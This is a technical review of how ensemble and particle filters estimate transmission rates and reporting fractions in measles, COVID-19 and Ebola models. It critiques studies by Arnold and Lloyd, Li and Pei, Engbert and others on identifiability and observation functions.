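Arnold and Lloyd simulated ten years of monthly reports for a population of 9.2 million. The true transmission rate was β(t) = 1800 (1 + 0.08 cos 2πt) per year. With an infectious period of 3.65 days, this gives an R0 of about 18. The reports included 60% of cases. The filter had 250 members, whose monthly constants started between 1,000 and 2,500.

With the periodic form, all 16 estimates settled by about the sixth year. Each monthly constant ended within 0.2% of its true value, and ρ was estimated at 0.6001. With drift and σ_ξ = 3.8, the estimate followed the general behaviour of the true β only after about year seven, and remained out of phase with it. The estimates of ρ and the starting values were also worse than with the periodic form. With σ_ξ = 0.5, the filter diverged around year three.

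The test favours the periodic form, because the true β repeated exactly. The data were also almost free of noise, with random errors in the reports that had a standard deviation of 0.1 cases, while births in this population would sustain nearly 9,000 reported cases a month. A companion test on a model of a nerve cell gave similar results with much noisier data, where the errors were 20% of the signal's standard deviation. Twenty repeating constants reproduced the cycle fairly accurately, and the drifting estimate followed the cycle out of phase.

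An ordinary least-squares fit of the same 16 unknowns recovered the monthly constants about as well as the filter. It missed E(0) by 10% and I(0) by 26%, compared with 0.13% for the filter, but the filter's advantage is probably an artefact. Its relative errors for S(0), E(0) and I(0) are identical to five figures, which suggests that each ensemble member started with all three true values multiplied by one common factor. If so, the filter had the correct ratios from the start and needed to estimate only the factor.

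### New York, Baltimore, and England and Wales

Arnold and Lloyd then applied the periodic method to reports from before widespread vaccination. They took the starting ranges for ρ from earlier studies of the same places.

| Place | Reports | Month with the lowest β | Starting range for ρ | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 60 cities | Weekly, 1948–1967 | September | 0.55–0.75 | 0.73 |
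| New York City | Monthly, 1945–1964 | July | 0.05–0.20 | 0.13 |
| Baltimore | Monthly, 1928–1960 | August | 0.20–0.40 | 0.33 |

Transmission was lowest in summer, rose when children returned to school, and dipped again in winter and spring. None of the three curves was a cosine. The filter received no school dates, so the agreement with the school year is good evidence that the method finds a real pattern.

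Arnold and Lloyd attribute the late minimum in England and Wales to later summer holidays, but British schools reopen in early September. Part of the delay may come from how they link the model to the case reports. Their formula counts a case on the day of infection, while a doctor can report it only after the child falls ill, more than a week later. Early September reports therefore reflect late August infections, so the estimated β would lag behind the true one.

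The other estimates are weaker evidence. The values of ρ stayed within ranges taken from the literature. S(0), E(0) and I(0) kept the initially assumed 25:4:1 ratio in all three places, so fitting changed only their overall size. Arnold and Lloyd made no forecasts from these fits.

The level of β also depends on the model. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Inverse Reconstruction of Time-Varying Transmission Rates Across Model Structures*, used eight compartmental models to calculate β(t) directly from a smooth curve through weekly influenza reports. The peaks and troughs came at nearly the same times in all eight, but models with an exposed or a vaccinated group gave higher values throughout. The estimated timing of the rises and falls in measles transmission is therefore probably more reliable than the values of the 12 constants.

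### Drift and repeating patterns in longer forecasts

A model whose transmission rate β drifts over time can also track real measles data. Li, Doroshenko and Osgood (2018), in *Applying particle filtering in both aggregated and age-structured population compartmental models*, applied a filter with 5,000 particles to 36 years of monthly reports from the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, modelling log β as a random walk. The typical monthly error was 105 cases, compared with 208 for the same SEIR model with a calibrated constant β. These errors measure fit, not forecast accuracy, because the filter had already used each month's report. A constant β is also an easy benchmark to beat for a seasonal disease.

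A version with separate groups for children under 15 and everyone older also predicted whether the next month would be an outbreak month. It gave a randomly chosen outbreak month a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen quiet month 89% of the time. When it raised an alarm only if at least half the particles predicted an outbreak, it caught 18 of the 33 outbreak months and raised 18 false alarms in the other 399 months.

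Forecasts over longer periods were much less accurate. When Li and colleagues stopped the updates at eight different months and let the model run on, the typical error over the rest of the record was 303 to 353 cases. In most of these runs, a typical step of the random walk multiplied or divided β by 2.2 within a month, so the particles soon spread out. This spread, which the constant-β model doesn't have, accounts for part of the error.

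A repeating β avoids that growth in uncertainty. Dalziel, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent Chaos of Measles Epidemics in the Prevaccination United States*, fitted a repeating set of two-weekly transmission rates to 20 years of measles in each of 80 cities. Simulations with these rates followed the epidemics closely for the whole 20 years without any corrections, although the rates were fitted to the same data.

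In England and Wales, the simulations worked from a wide range of starting values for S and I. In most US cities, tiny changes in the starting values led to quite different epidemics. Transmission stayed low for slightly longer in summer than in England and Wales, which made the US epidemics chaotic. Even a model with the correct seasonal shape could not forecast them many years ahead, because nobody can estimate the starting S precisely enough. A filter would still help with shorter forecasts, since it keeps correcting S and I.

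### When the pattern breaks

Vaccination changes the cycle of epidemics, but it need not change the cycle of β. Yang, Li and Shaman (2019), in *Characteristics of measles epidemics in China (1951-2004) and implications for elimination*, studied Beijing, Guangzhou and Shandong province before and after vaccination began. For contacts among children aged 1 to 14 they wrote

β(t) ∝ [1 + b₁ Term(t)] × [1 + b₂ cos(2π(t − 23)/365)]

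where t is the day of the year and Term(t) is 1 during school terms, −1 in the summer break and 0.5 in the winter break, when people mix more around the Chinese New Year. The filter re-estimated the amplitudes b₁ and b₂ every year, and the model took births and vaccinations from records. Cases fell steeply after vaccination, but the estimated R0 stayed near 16 in all three places.

Because the model included vaccination, immunity could account for the fall in cases. In the SEIR model with 12 constants, by contrast, every newborn is susceptible. If the filter ran into the vaccine years, it could match the falling reports only by lowering β, ρ or S, and the constants would be a compromise between the two periods.

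Changes in behaviour alter β itself. Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes serious chest infections in infants, used to peak every winter in the United States. According to *Seasonality of Respiratory Syncytial Virus*, a report on 2017 to 2023, school closures, masking and similar measures kept it at historically low levels in 2020. The next epidemic began in late spring 2021, and large epidemics followed because more people had remained susceptible. A model that reused β from earlier years would have forecast an ordinary winter epidemic for 2020–21.

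The 12-constant filter would also recover slowly from such a break, because after ten years of data an unexpected report hardly changes its constants. If schools close in March, the lower reports for that month mainly correct β₃, and the filter still begins April with the β₄ of normal years. If the filter lowered β₃, it would apply the lower value again the next March, after the schools had reopened.

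*When Artificial Parameter Evolution Gets Real* (Arnold, 2022) returned to the random walk for cases where how a parameter varies may itself change drastically. One of its two particle filters estimates the variance of the random steps along with the parameter, so the modeller doesn't have to fix σ_ξ in advance. Arnold and Lloyd suggested combining a known structure with drift but did not test it.

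### New cases or current cases

Every filter needs an observation function, a formula that predicts the reported number from the model's state. Prevalence is the number of people infectious at one moment, and incidence is the number of new infections during an interval. Most surveillance systems report something close to incidence, but some epidemic studies have compared reports directly with I, the prevalence.

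Suppose 18 people are infectious on an average day, each for 3.65 days. A month of 30.4 days then brings 18 × 30.4/3.65 = 150 new infections, and if 70% are reported, the health authority publishes 105 cases. A modeller who reads this figure as prevalence enters 105 infectious people into the filter, almost six times too many. Correcting for under-reporting increases the error, since 105/0.7 = 150 is more than eight times too many.

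In a steady epidemic, the ratio of incidence to prevalence is the reporting interval divided by the infectious period. With daily reports and a five-day infectious period, the same mistake would make prevalence five times too low. In a real epidemic, no constant factor corrects the mistake, because a monthly total counts cases over the whole month, while I is the prevalence on its last day.

Mitchell and Arnold (2021), in *Analyzing the Effects of Observation Function Selection in Ensemble Kalman Filtering*, measured how the choice of observation function affects error, using an SIR model of 90,000 people with measles-like parameters. They simulated ten years of monthly incidence with 70% reporting, then ran a 100-member EnKF with each of four observation functions. The table gives root-mean-square errors, calculated from their mean squared errors. For scale, about 5,000 people are susceptible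 on average.

| Reports treated as | Error in S, β known | Error in S, mean and amplitude of β estimated | Error in S, β drifting | Error in I, β drifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, I | 888 | 10,200 | 6,900 | 51 |
| Under-reported prevalence, ρI | 1,360 | 10,100 | 10,000 | 62 |
| Incidence, ∫βSI/N dt | 318 | 3,600 | 3,000 | 7.7 |
| Under-reported incidence, ρ∫βSI/N dt (correct) | 5 | 15 | 127 | 0.8 |

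Treating incidence as prevalence gave the wrong size and shape for the epidemic, and the estimates of β did not converge. As in the small example, the version with ρ had larger errors in I.

Ignoring under-reporting affected the estimate of I less, but it reduced the estimated mean of β to 55% of its true value. The model adds about 1,800 susceptible children a year, but only 70% of the infections that remove them are reported, so the filter overestimates S. Because Re has to average about 1 over many years, overestimating S lowers the estimate of β. With drift, the estimate of β fell below the range of the true values for the same reason.

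The error takes longer to appear in a single epidemic. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) found that a fit that ignores under-reporting estimates β almost correctly at first but underestimates it later, which could lead a health agency to declare the epidemic under control too soon. If half the population has been infected and a quarter of cases were reported, the model still treats 87.5% of the population as susceptible instead of 50%, so it matches the observed growth with a β that is only 57% of the true value.

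Mitchell and Arnold conclude that wrong estimates also harm forecasts, though they did not make any. Next month's forecast might still look reasonable, because the errors in β and S partly cancel. But 1,000 new infections shrink a susceptible group of 5,000 by 20% and one of 9,000 by only 11%, so a model that overestimates S that much would forecast outbreaks that slow down too late.

### What a larger observation error variance can repair

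Mitchell and Arnold also tested whether assuming more error in the reports would compensate for a wrong observation function. They raised the assumed standard deviation of a report from 1 case to as many as 25. With β known, this cut the mean squared error in S about tenfold for incidence without under-reporting and for under-reported prevalence. Raising it to 10 cases gave nearly all of the improvement. A Poisson distribution would give a standard deviation of about 10 for 100 reports, so the initial value of 1 was far too small for real counts. Temfack and Wyse avoid a fixed value by calculating the variance from each week's forecast ensemble.

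The larger variance only partly corrected the errors. The filter that treated incidence as prevalence still overestimated the number of infectious people in several peak years. When the filter ignored under-reporting and also had to estimate the mean and amplitude of β, a standard deviation of 25 reduced the error in S from 3,600 to about 1,500, but the estimates of the mean and amplitude stayed too low. When β drifted, the larger variance did not significantly improve the results with any of the four functions.

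Giving the reports less weight helps when the model's β is correct, but a drifting β has to be estimated from the reports. The variance also describes random errors that average out, but missing 30% of cases makes every report too low.

A modeller can detect the problem from the innovations, without knowing the true epidemic. Mitchell and Arnold divided the filter's predicted innovation variance, P + V, by the squared innovations and averaged this ratio over time. With β known, the ratio was about 1 for the correct observation function and between 0.2 and 0.6 for the other three, whose forecasts missed the reports by more than the filter predicted. The ratio also rises when the modeller increases V, so a ratio closer to 1 after such a change is not evidence that the observation function is right.

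## COVID-19 in China, January 2020: estimating infections that nobody reported

The measles studies took a starting range for the reporting fraction ρ from earlier research, but none existed for COVID-19 in January 2020. Many infections were mild, and doctors might have been recording nearly all of them or only a few per cent. The fraction mattered for policy because isolating known patients cannot stop an epidemic that undiagnosed people are spreading. Li, Pei and colleagues (2020), in *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (SARS-CoV-2)*, estimated ρ with the EAKF from two weeks of reports, 801 cases in total, and concluded that China had recorded about one infection in seven. With so few reports, ρ is not identifiable from a single city's data.

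### One case curve fits any reporting fraction

Let c(t) be the number of newly infected people per day who appear in the reports of one city, and C(t) their total so far. Ignore reporting delays, and assume that the fraction ρ is constant. Whatever value of ρ the modeller picks, the SIR model can reproduce the curve exactly:

1. Divide the reports by ρ, which gives c(t)/ρ new infections per day.
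2. Subtract these infections from the susceptible group: S(t) = S(0) − C(t)/ρ.
3. Add them to the infectious group, which people leave at the rate γ: dI/dt = c(t)/ρ − γI. If the starting value is I(0) = J(0)/ρ, the solution is I(t) = J(t)/ρ, where J(t) = J(0)e^(−γt) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−γ(t−s)) c(s) ds does not depend on ρ.
4. Choose the transmission rate that produces exactly these infections:

β(t) = N × (c(t)/ρ) / (S(t) I(t)) = N c(t) / (S(t) J(t))

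The only condition is that susceptible people never run out, so ρ has to be larger than C(t)/S(0). Putting β(t) into the formula for the effective reproduction number gives

Re(t) = β(t) D S(t)/N = D c(t)/J(t)

and ρ has dropped out. If the modeller starts every version with the same I(0) instead, Re depends slightly on ρ at first, but the difference fades within a few infectious periods. The basic reproduction number R0(t) = Re(t) N/S(t) still depends on ρ through S.

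Suppose a city of one million people, all susceptible at the start, has reported 50,000 cases. Reports are growing by 5% a day and the infectious period is four days, so Re is 1.2.

| Reporting fraction ρ | Infected so far | Susceptible share | Re | R0 | Further reported cases before the peak, if β stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100,000 | 90% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 75,000 |
| 20% | 250,000 | 75% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 25,000 |
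| 10% | 500,000 | 50% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 8,300 |
| 6.25% | 800,000 | 20% | 1.2 | 6.0 | 2,100 |

All four versions fit the past perfectly, but their forecasts of the rest of the epidemic differ widely. The city now reports about 2,500 cases a day. With β unchanged, the epidemic peaks within a day if ρ is 6.25% and in about three days if ρ is 10%, but it keeps growing for weeks if ρ is 50%.

A modeller who assumes a constant β can learn something about ρ from how quickly growth slows, because a low ρ means that the susceptible group is shrinking faster. This did not help in January 2020, when growth had not yet begun to slow for lack of susceptible people. Even 20,000 infections would have been only about 0.2% of Wuhan's 11 million people.

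The estimate of Re is also reliable only while ρ is constant. If testing improves so that ρ rises by 5% a day, reports grow 5% a day faster than infections, and with a four-day infectious period the estimate is too high by 0.2.

### Two kinds of infection in 375 cities

Li, Pei and colleagues divided infectious people into a documented group I_d, whose symptoms are severe enough that a test eventually confirms them, and an undocumented group I_u. In each city,

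dS/dt = −β S (I_d + μ I_u)/N + travel

dE/dt = β S (I_d + μ I_u)/N − E/Z + travel

dI_d/dt = ρ E/Z − I_d/D

dI_u/dt = (1 − ρ) E/Z − I_u/D + travel

Z is the average latent period, between infection and becoming infectious, and μ is the contagiousness of an undocumented person relative to a documented one. The reproduction number at the start of the epidemic averages over the two groups:

Re = β D [ρ + (1 − ρ) μ]

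The travel terms connect the cities. Location data from the technology company Tencent give the number of people M_ij who go from city j to city i each day. The model multiplies this number by a factor θ because the data miss some trips. It assumes that infected people are as common among the travellers as among everyone in city j who can travel. It also assumes that documented patients do not travel, so they have no travel term.

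The six parameters β, μ, Z, D, ρ and θ are the same in every city. The data are 5,250 daily counts (375 cities for 14 days), more than four fifths of them zero.

### Iterated filtering around the EAKF

The researchers put the EAKF inside iterated filtering, which passes through the same record repeatedly to find the best constant parameters. TensorFlow's *Substantial Undocumented Infection Facilitates the Rapid Dissemination of Novel Coronavirus (SARS-CoV2)*, a reproduction of the study with public code, goes through the procedure:

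1. Start 300 ensemble members with parameter values spread over wide ranges, such as 2% to 100% for ρ. Give each member between 0 and 2,000 exposed people in Wuhan and, separately, between 0 and 2,000 undocumented infectious people. Place a few more in cities that receive travellers from Wuhan.
2. Each day, widen the ensemble with an inflation factor of 1.1 and run it forward, with random variation in every flow. Give each new documented case a random reporting delay, nine days on average, to predict that day's reports.
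3. Correct each city's compartments with that city's report, using the EAKF. Add up the corrections that all the cities imply for the six shared parameters.
4. After day 14, average each parameter over all members and days.
5. Begin the next pass with new parameter values scattered around these averages, with 10% less scatter each time. Stop after ten passes.

In the tenth and last pass, the search noise still has a standard deviation of about a fifth of a parameter's allowed range.

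Li, Pei and colleagues ran the inference 1,000 times, and the TensorFlow version calculates its credible intervals from repeated runs of this kind on the same data. The spread between runs measures how much the estimates depend on random starting values, and it can be much narrower than the range of parameter values that would fit the data almost equally well.

The assumed standard deviation of the observation error is half the reported count, with a minimum of 2, so the filter gives more weight to low reports than to high ones. Suppose the ensemble predicts 10 cases with a variance of 25. A report of 20 has an error variance V of 100 and a gain of 0.2, so it raises the estimate by 2 cases. A report of 0 has V = 4 and a gain of 0.86, so it lowers the estimate by 8.6 cases.

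### Before and after the travel ban

China restricted travel from Wuhan on 23 January. The researchers fitted the model to reports from the two weeks before the ban and, separately, to later reports. For the later fits, they reduced travel in the model by 98% to and from Wuhan and by 80% between other cities, and shortened the average reporting delay to six days. They estimated a latent period Z of 3.7 days and an infectious period D of 3.5 days before the ban, and both estimates changed little afterwards. The table gives the other main estimates with their 95% intervals.

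| Quantity | 10–23 January | 24 January – 3 February | 24 January – 8 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting fraction ρ | 14% (10–18) | 65% (60–69) | 69% (65–72) |
| Relative contagiousness μ | 0.55 (0.46–0.62) | 0.50 (0.37–0.69) | 0.43 (0.31–0.61) |
| Transmission rate β, per day | 1.12 (1.06–1.19) | 0.52 (0.42–0.72) | 0.35 (0.28–0.45) |
| Re | 2.38 (2.03–2.77) | 1.34 (1.10–1.67) | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |

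A person with an undocumented infection was about half as contagious as someone with a documented one, but there were six times as many of them. In the simulations, people with undocumented infections caused 86% of all infections before the ban. Setting μ to 0, so that these people infected nobody, reduced reported cases by 79% across China. The drop was this large because, by the formula for Re, Re would have been only 0.54 without undocumented transmission.

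The 801 reported cases are less than 5% of the 16,829 infections that the model estimates for those two weeks, although ρ is 14%. Most of the difference comes from the delay, since many people whose infections would eventually be documented had not yet been diagnosed by 23 January.

The estimates for the later periods are less certain because each fit assumes constant parameters, but transmission, testing and people's willingness to see a doctor all changed within days. Li, Pei and colleagues advise caution with these results for the same reason.

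### What many cities can add

The researchers argue that the parameters become identifiable with travel data and 375 cities. In the model, exposed and undocumented people can travel but documented patients cannot, so the disease's arrival in new cities provides information about infections that nobody counted. They tested the method on synthetic outbreaks generated by the model. It estimated all six parameters accurately and could distinguish outbreaks with a high ρ and a low μ from those with a low ρ and a high μ. On the real data, they ran 300 simulations for each combination of ρ and μ, and the likelihood was highest near the estimated values.

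These tests give only limited support. The synthetic outbreaks come from the same model that the filter uses, so they cannot reveal errors in the model. The likelihood comparison kept the other parameters at their estimated values, so a different ρ might fit as well if θ or the initial number of infections also changed.

A rough calculation suggests that this is a real possibility. If ρ were 50% instead of 14%, μ were 0.23 instead of 0.55, and there were only 28% as many infections, Re would still be 2.38 and Wuhan's expected reports would be about the same. Because more patients would be documented and stay put, about 15% fewer infected people would travel for each new infection. Raising θ from 1.36 to 1.59 would make up for this, and 1.59 is within the range of 1 to 1.75 that the filter allowed.

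The average number of reports in each city is therefore nearly the same in both versions. The scatter around that average differs, because chance matters more in a small outbreak with half its infections reported than in a large one with a seventh reported. The estimate of ρ then depends on whether the model contains the right amount of randomness.

A direct measurement of how many people were infected would avoid the problem. Several governments flew their citizens home from Wuhan and tested them, and Li, Pei and colleagues found that the infection rate among these evacuees agreed with their estimate. This is probably the best evidence in the study because it does not rely on the case reports. But the evacuees were few, they left after 23 January, they may have lived differently from other residents, and their test results give no information about μ.

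### Seeding, delays and the travel of 2018

Several inputs were assumptions that the filter could not correct, or could correct only in part.

The reporting delay directly affects the estimated number of infections. With the estimated parameters, infections grow by about 15% a day. At that rate, with an average delay of nine days, the reports on a given day equal about 36% of the documented cases that became infectious that day. With a six-day delay they would equal 48%, so the same reports would correspond to a quarter fewer infections or a ρ that is a quarter lower.

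The researchers tried average delays of 6 to 10 days and limits of 1,500 to 2,500 on the initial infections in Wuhan, and the parameter estimates stayed similar. The estimated total number of infections varied more. The February 2020 preprint, *Substantial undocumented infection facilitates the rapid dissemination of novel coronavirus (COVID-19)*, used a limit of 5,000 initial infections and an average delay of ten days. It also estimated a ρ of 14%, but put the total number of infections at 28,898, compared with 16,829 in the published article. Both versions gave very wide ranges for this total, and the published range was 3,797 to 30,271.

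The travel data came from the 2018 Lunar New Year period. The researchers matched days by their distance from the holiday, so 1 February 2018 stood for 10 January 2020. Tencent recorded 1.73 billion trips in that season, while the transport ministry recorded 2.97 billion, a ratio of 1.72. The filter's estimate of θ was only 1.36, so either θ partly compensates for other errors or travel in 2020 differed from travel in 2018.

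### A better fit with different answers

Li, Ionides and colleagues (2024), in *Inference on spatiotemporal dynamics for coupled biological populations*, re-analysed the same reports with a block particle filter, which resamples each city separately. They first checked the travel data from Tencent, which listed only the ten largest outflows from each city per day. As a result, ten small cities in the model had no incoming travellers, so the virus could never reach them in the model. Some of these cities reported cases, so strictly speaking the observed data were impossible under the model.

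Li, Ionides and colleagues repaired this by adding a little travel between all cities. They then calculated the log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts each day's reports from the earlier ones. Differences of even a few units are meaningful. With the original parameter values, the repaired model scored −14,985. A simple statistical model with no epidemic in it, which treats each city's daily counts as random draws around a constant average, scored −11,258. Part of the gap may arise because they did not refit the repaired model, but simulations from the original model also varied much less than the real reports did.

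They then added random variation to the transmission rate and refitted everything, which raised the score to −9,088. The estimated infectious period was now 35 days before the lockdown and 2.4 days after it, and the estimated R0 before the lockdown was 13. The early reports are too few to rule out such values. The 2023 preprint of the re-analysis, *Inference on spatiotemporal dynamics for networks of biological populations*, traces their better fit largely to one day, 27 January, when Wuhan's reported cases jumped. The long infectious period gave the model many infections to explain the jump, but the jump may simply reflect a change in reporting.

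Li, Ionides and colleagues therefore required the latent and infectious periods to be the same before and after the lockdown. The score fell only slightly, to −9,117.

| Quantity | Original study, before → after | Re-analysis, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting fraction ρ | 14% → 69% | 8% → 48% |
| Relative contagiousness μ | 0.55 → 0.43 | 1.00 → 0.78 |
| Latent period, days | 3.69 → 3.42 | 0.72 |
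| Infectious period, days | 3.47 → 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Reproduction number | 2.38 → 0.98 | 3.51 → 0.70 |

In both the original analysis and the re-analysis, China missed the great majority of infections before the lockdown. In the re-analysis, however, people with undocumented infections were as contagious as those with documented ones, and the lockdown cut the reproduction number by a factor of 5.0 instead of 2.4.

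The new values fit better but may not be right. Their latent period of 0.72 days is hard to believe for COVID-19, since other modellers assume three to five days. Without the random variation, they would also make infections double every 1.6 days before the lockdown, compared with 4.6 days in the original study. The variation slows the growth of a typical outbreak, but the fit may still depend on fast early spread to reproduce the surge in reports that followed.

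### What antibody surveys found

Antibody surveys can detect past infections that were never reported. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home and quarantine measures on COVID-19 spread*, cite a survey estimate that about 6.8% of infections in Wuhan before April 2020 were reported. Surveys in Milan and London both implied 7.1%. These results support the claim that most infections went unreported, though the 14% figure for Wuhan was probably too high.

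The surveys are much harder to reconcile with the estimates for the weeks after the ban. If Wuhan had reported 14% of infections before 23 January and 65% afterwards, the overall share would lie between those figures and could not be 6.8%. The re-analysis, with 8% and 48%, has the same problem. Both models use one reporting fraction for the whole country, but Wuhan may have missed a far larger share of its infections than other cities did. The starting range probably mattered too. In the original study's preprint, ρ started between 20% and 100% for the period after the ban, so the filter was unlikely to find a value near 7%.

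Zhang and colleagues also estimated ρ by running an EAKF on each city's case reports separately. They got 7.4% for Wuhan, 8.6% for New York, 7.4% for Milan and 7.6% for London, close to the survey estimates. But they had started ρ between 2% and 12%, whose midpoint is 7%, and had taken the range for μ from earlier studies. ρ hardly moved from the middle of its starting range, as expected from the derivation for a single city, so the agreement with the surveys comes mainly from the choice of that range.

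## COVID-19 in German counties: small populations and chance

The study of China used a single transmission rate for 375 cities. In Germany in the spring of 2020, the epidemic differed so much between regions that one national rate would have described few of them well. But many counties reported only a handful of cases a day, so few that chance alone can make an epidemic seem to speed up or die out. To account for this, Engbert, Rabe and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Data Assimilation of the Stochastic SEIR Epidemic Model*, simulated every infection separately and corrected each county's simulation with that county's daily reports.

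### What chance does in a county of 100,000

Suppose five people in a county of 100,000 are infectious, nobody is incubating the virus, the infectious period averages three days, and Re is 1.2. These five people cause two infections a day on average. The actual number varies roughly as a Poisson distribution, so there is a 14% chance of no infections on the first day and a 14% chance of four or more. If the same share of all Germans were infectious, they would cause about 1,700 infections a day on average, and chance would typically change that number by only 2% or 3%.

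Chance can also end an outbreak that the SEIR equations predict will grow, because all the infectious people may happen to recover before infecting anyone. With n infectious people, the probability that every chain of infection dies out is about (1/Re)ⁿ. For Re = 1.2, this is 40% with five infectious people and 0.01% with 50.

Early data are of little help in predicting whether a small outbreak will become large. *Estimating the Probability of a Major Outbreak* simulated SEIR outbreaks with exactly known parameters and found that the timing of the first few deaths had essentially no power to predict an outbreak's eventual size category, large or not.

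### One event at a time

Engbert and colleagues use an SEIR model without births or deaths. They fix the average latent period at 5.2 days (a = 1/5.2) and the average infectious period at three days (g = 1/3), which leaves β as the only unknown parameter. An epidemic grows if β is above 1/3 per day. Their simulation uses an algorithm that Daniel Gillespie published in 1976:

1. Calculate the rates of the three possible events. Infections happen at the rate βSI/N, exposed people become infectious at the rate aE, and infectious people recover at the rate gI.
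2. Add up the three rates and draw the waiting time until the next event from an exponential distribution whose mean is one divided by this total.
3. Choose which event happens, with probabilities proportional to the rates.
4. Move one person to the next compartment and start again.

With 10 exposed and 6 infectious people and a β of 0.6, the rates are 3.6, 1.9 and 2.0 events per day. The total is 7.5, so the next event comes after 3.2 hours on average and has a 48% probability of being an infection. An infection would raise the number of exposed people in the county to 11, which would change all later rates.

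Two runs with identical parameters therefore produce different epidemics. In most filters described so far, much of the ensemble's spread comes from members with different parameter values. Here all 100 members share the same β and differ only because of chance and uncertain starting values.

### A separate filter for each candidate β

Engbert and colleagues choose a range of candidate values for β and run a complete EnKF for each one. They say that putting β into an augmented state was unsuitable because β and the compartments interact in a strongly nonlinear way, though they show no comparison.

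The filter compares I + R, the number of people who have ever become infectious, with the cumulative number of reported cases. Each day it moves the ensemble mean by the usual Kalman gain K times the innovation and shrinks every member's distance from the mean by the factor 1 − K/2. This update needs no random noise, but it leaves the ensemble slightly too wide. In the five-member example with a gain of 0.667, the variance would drop from 1,000 to 444 instead of the correct 333.

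The ensemble's forecasts also provide a score for the candidate β. Let m and P be the mean and variance of the predicted total, y the reported total, and V the observation error variance. The score for day t is

L(t, β) = (m − y)² / [2(P + V)] + ½ log(P + V)

This is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian likelihood, without a constant, so a lower score is better. The first term penalises forecasts that miss the report, measured against the error that the filter expected. The second term penalises vague forecasts. Without it, a candidate could score well simply by having an ensemble so wide that no report would count as a surprise. For example, if the reported total is 160 and V is 10, three candidates might score as follows:

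| Candidate β | Predicted total m | Variance P | Misfit term | Spread term | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 150 | 15 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 3.61 |
| 0.6 | 157 | 30 | 0.11 | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 160 | 190 | 0.00 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

The candidate 0.6 has the best score, although 0.9 predicted the total exactly.

If β is constant, the best estimate is the candidate with the lowest sum of daily scores. To follow a changing β, Engbert and colleagues choose the best candidate separately for each day. Only about 9% of the people infected during a day become infectious by the end of it, so that day's transmission hardly affects the next total. The candidates differ mainly in how many exposed people their ensembles have built up over the previous days, so each daily estimate also depends on earlier transmission.

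Running a filter for every candidate value avoids the regression that links β to the case counts, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of unknown parameters. With 20 candidate values for each parameter and 100 ensemble members, one parameter requires 2,000 simulated epidemics and four require 16 million. Engbert and colleagues recommend other methods for more than three or four parameters.

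### From a simulated epidemic to 320 regions

They first tested the method on a simulated epidemic with a true β of 0.6. With only ten observations, the β with the lowest total score was close to 0.6. This is encouraging for such a short record, but the test used a single epidemic simulated from the same model with a constant β. They did not test whether the daily estimates could follow a known change in β.

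For Cologne, a city of 1.1 million, 27 days of reports gave a β of about 0.7, which corresponds to an R0 of 2.1. Schools closed and a contact ban began during those weeks, so this constant β lies between the values for different conditions.

Engbert and colleagues then estimated β day by day in 320 of Germany's 412 counties. Most regions closed their schools from 16 March, and large-scale contact bans followed on 22 March. They compared each region's average β for 17–19 March with its average for 31 March–2 April and found a statistically significant fall (p < 0.01). They do not give its average size, and they describe it as clear in the text but as a small decrease in the caption to their graph of the daily averages. With 320 regions, even a modest fall would be statistically significant, especially since the regions shared the same national measures and are not independent tests.

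The estimates also varied widely between regions. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences in contacts, but some must be chance. A county with ten new cases a day has about 30 in three days, and under a Poisson distribution that total has a standard deviation of 18% of its mean. The model treats each region as isolated, so infections that people bring in from neighbouring counties also raise the estimate.

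The starting values could distort the early estimates. The filter starts when a region has at least 30 reported cases, and counts them all as still infectious. For every 30 cases, it starts with 30 infectious and 52 exposed people. In an epidemic growing by 15% a day, the same model would have only about 9 infectious and 23 exposed people for every 30 cases so far. Until the daily updates remove the surplus, low values of β will fit the reports too well. This matters most for regions that reached 30 cases shortly before 17 March.

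### The forecasts

Simulations started from the corrected ensemble on 26 March closely matched the later reports, with roughly constant daily cases in Cologne and a slow decline in Münster. However, the simulations seem to have used daily estimates of β that were partly based on those same reports, so the match is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

A better test starts on 16 April and keeps β at its average for 14–16 April. This forecast continued to match the reports, which run to 30 April, for the article's two counties, Heinsberg and Warendorf. In a second scenario, β returned to its value from 17–19 March, as if the government had lifted every restriction, and cases rose steeply. Nobody can check that scenario, because Germany did not lift every restriction at once. The University of Potsdam's *Calculating the corona pandemic* (2020) describes both forecasts, which were published on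 a website for nearly all counties.

All members of a forecast share one β, so the spread leaves out uncertainty about β. The model also assumes that every infection is reported. If only one in five were, the county with five known infectious people would have 25, and the chance of the outbreak dying out would be 1% instead of 40%. Engbert and colleagues warn that forecasts for months ahead would need an estimate of undocumented infections. The published version also used data as corrected by 22 June, which forecasters did not have in April.

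### Running totals and repeated errors

The filter assumes that errors in successive daily cumulative totals are independent, with a variance V of 10 in every county. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) criticise this kind of fit in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*. If a laboratory reports ten false cases on Monday, every later total includes them until somebody corrects the record, so a fit that treats the totals as independent counts the same mistake many times.

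King and colleagues simulated 1,500 Ebola-like epidemics with a stochastic SEIR model, then fitted the deterministic version to weekly counts and to cumulative totals. Both kinds of data gave about the right R0 on average, but with cumulative totals the 99% confidence intervals contained the true R0 only about 25% of the time. Published estimates for the West African epidemic suggest the same problem. The review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* found that the typical interval for R0 was about 85% narrower in models fitted to cumulative counts, although this is based on only 16 estimates.

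Modellers sometimes have to use cumulative counts. *Changing Burial Practices Explain Temporal Trends in the 2014 Ebola Outbreak* (2017) used them because health authorities published nothing else until late in the epidemic. Corrections also sometimes made the totals fall, so calculating weekly counts from them would have given negative numbers. This defence does not apply to Germany, where daily new cases were available for every county. Temfack and Wyse avoid the problem by comparing new cases with new infections in each interval.

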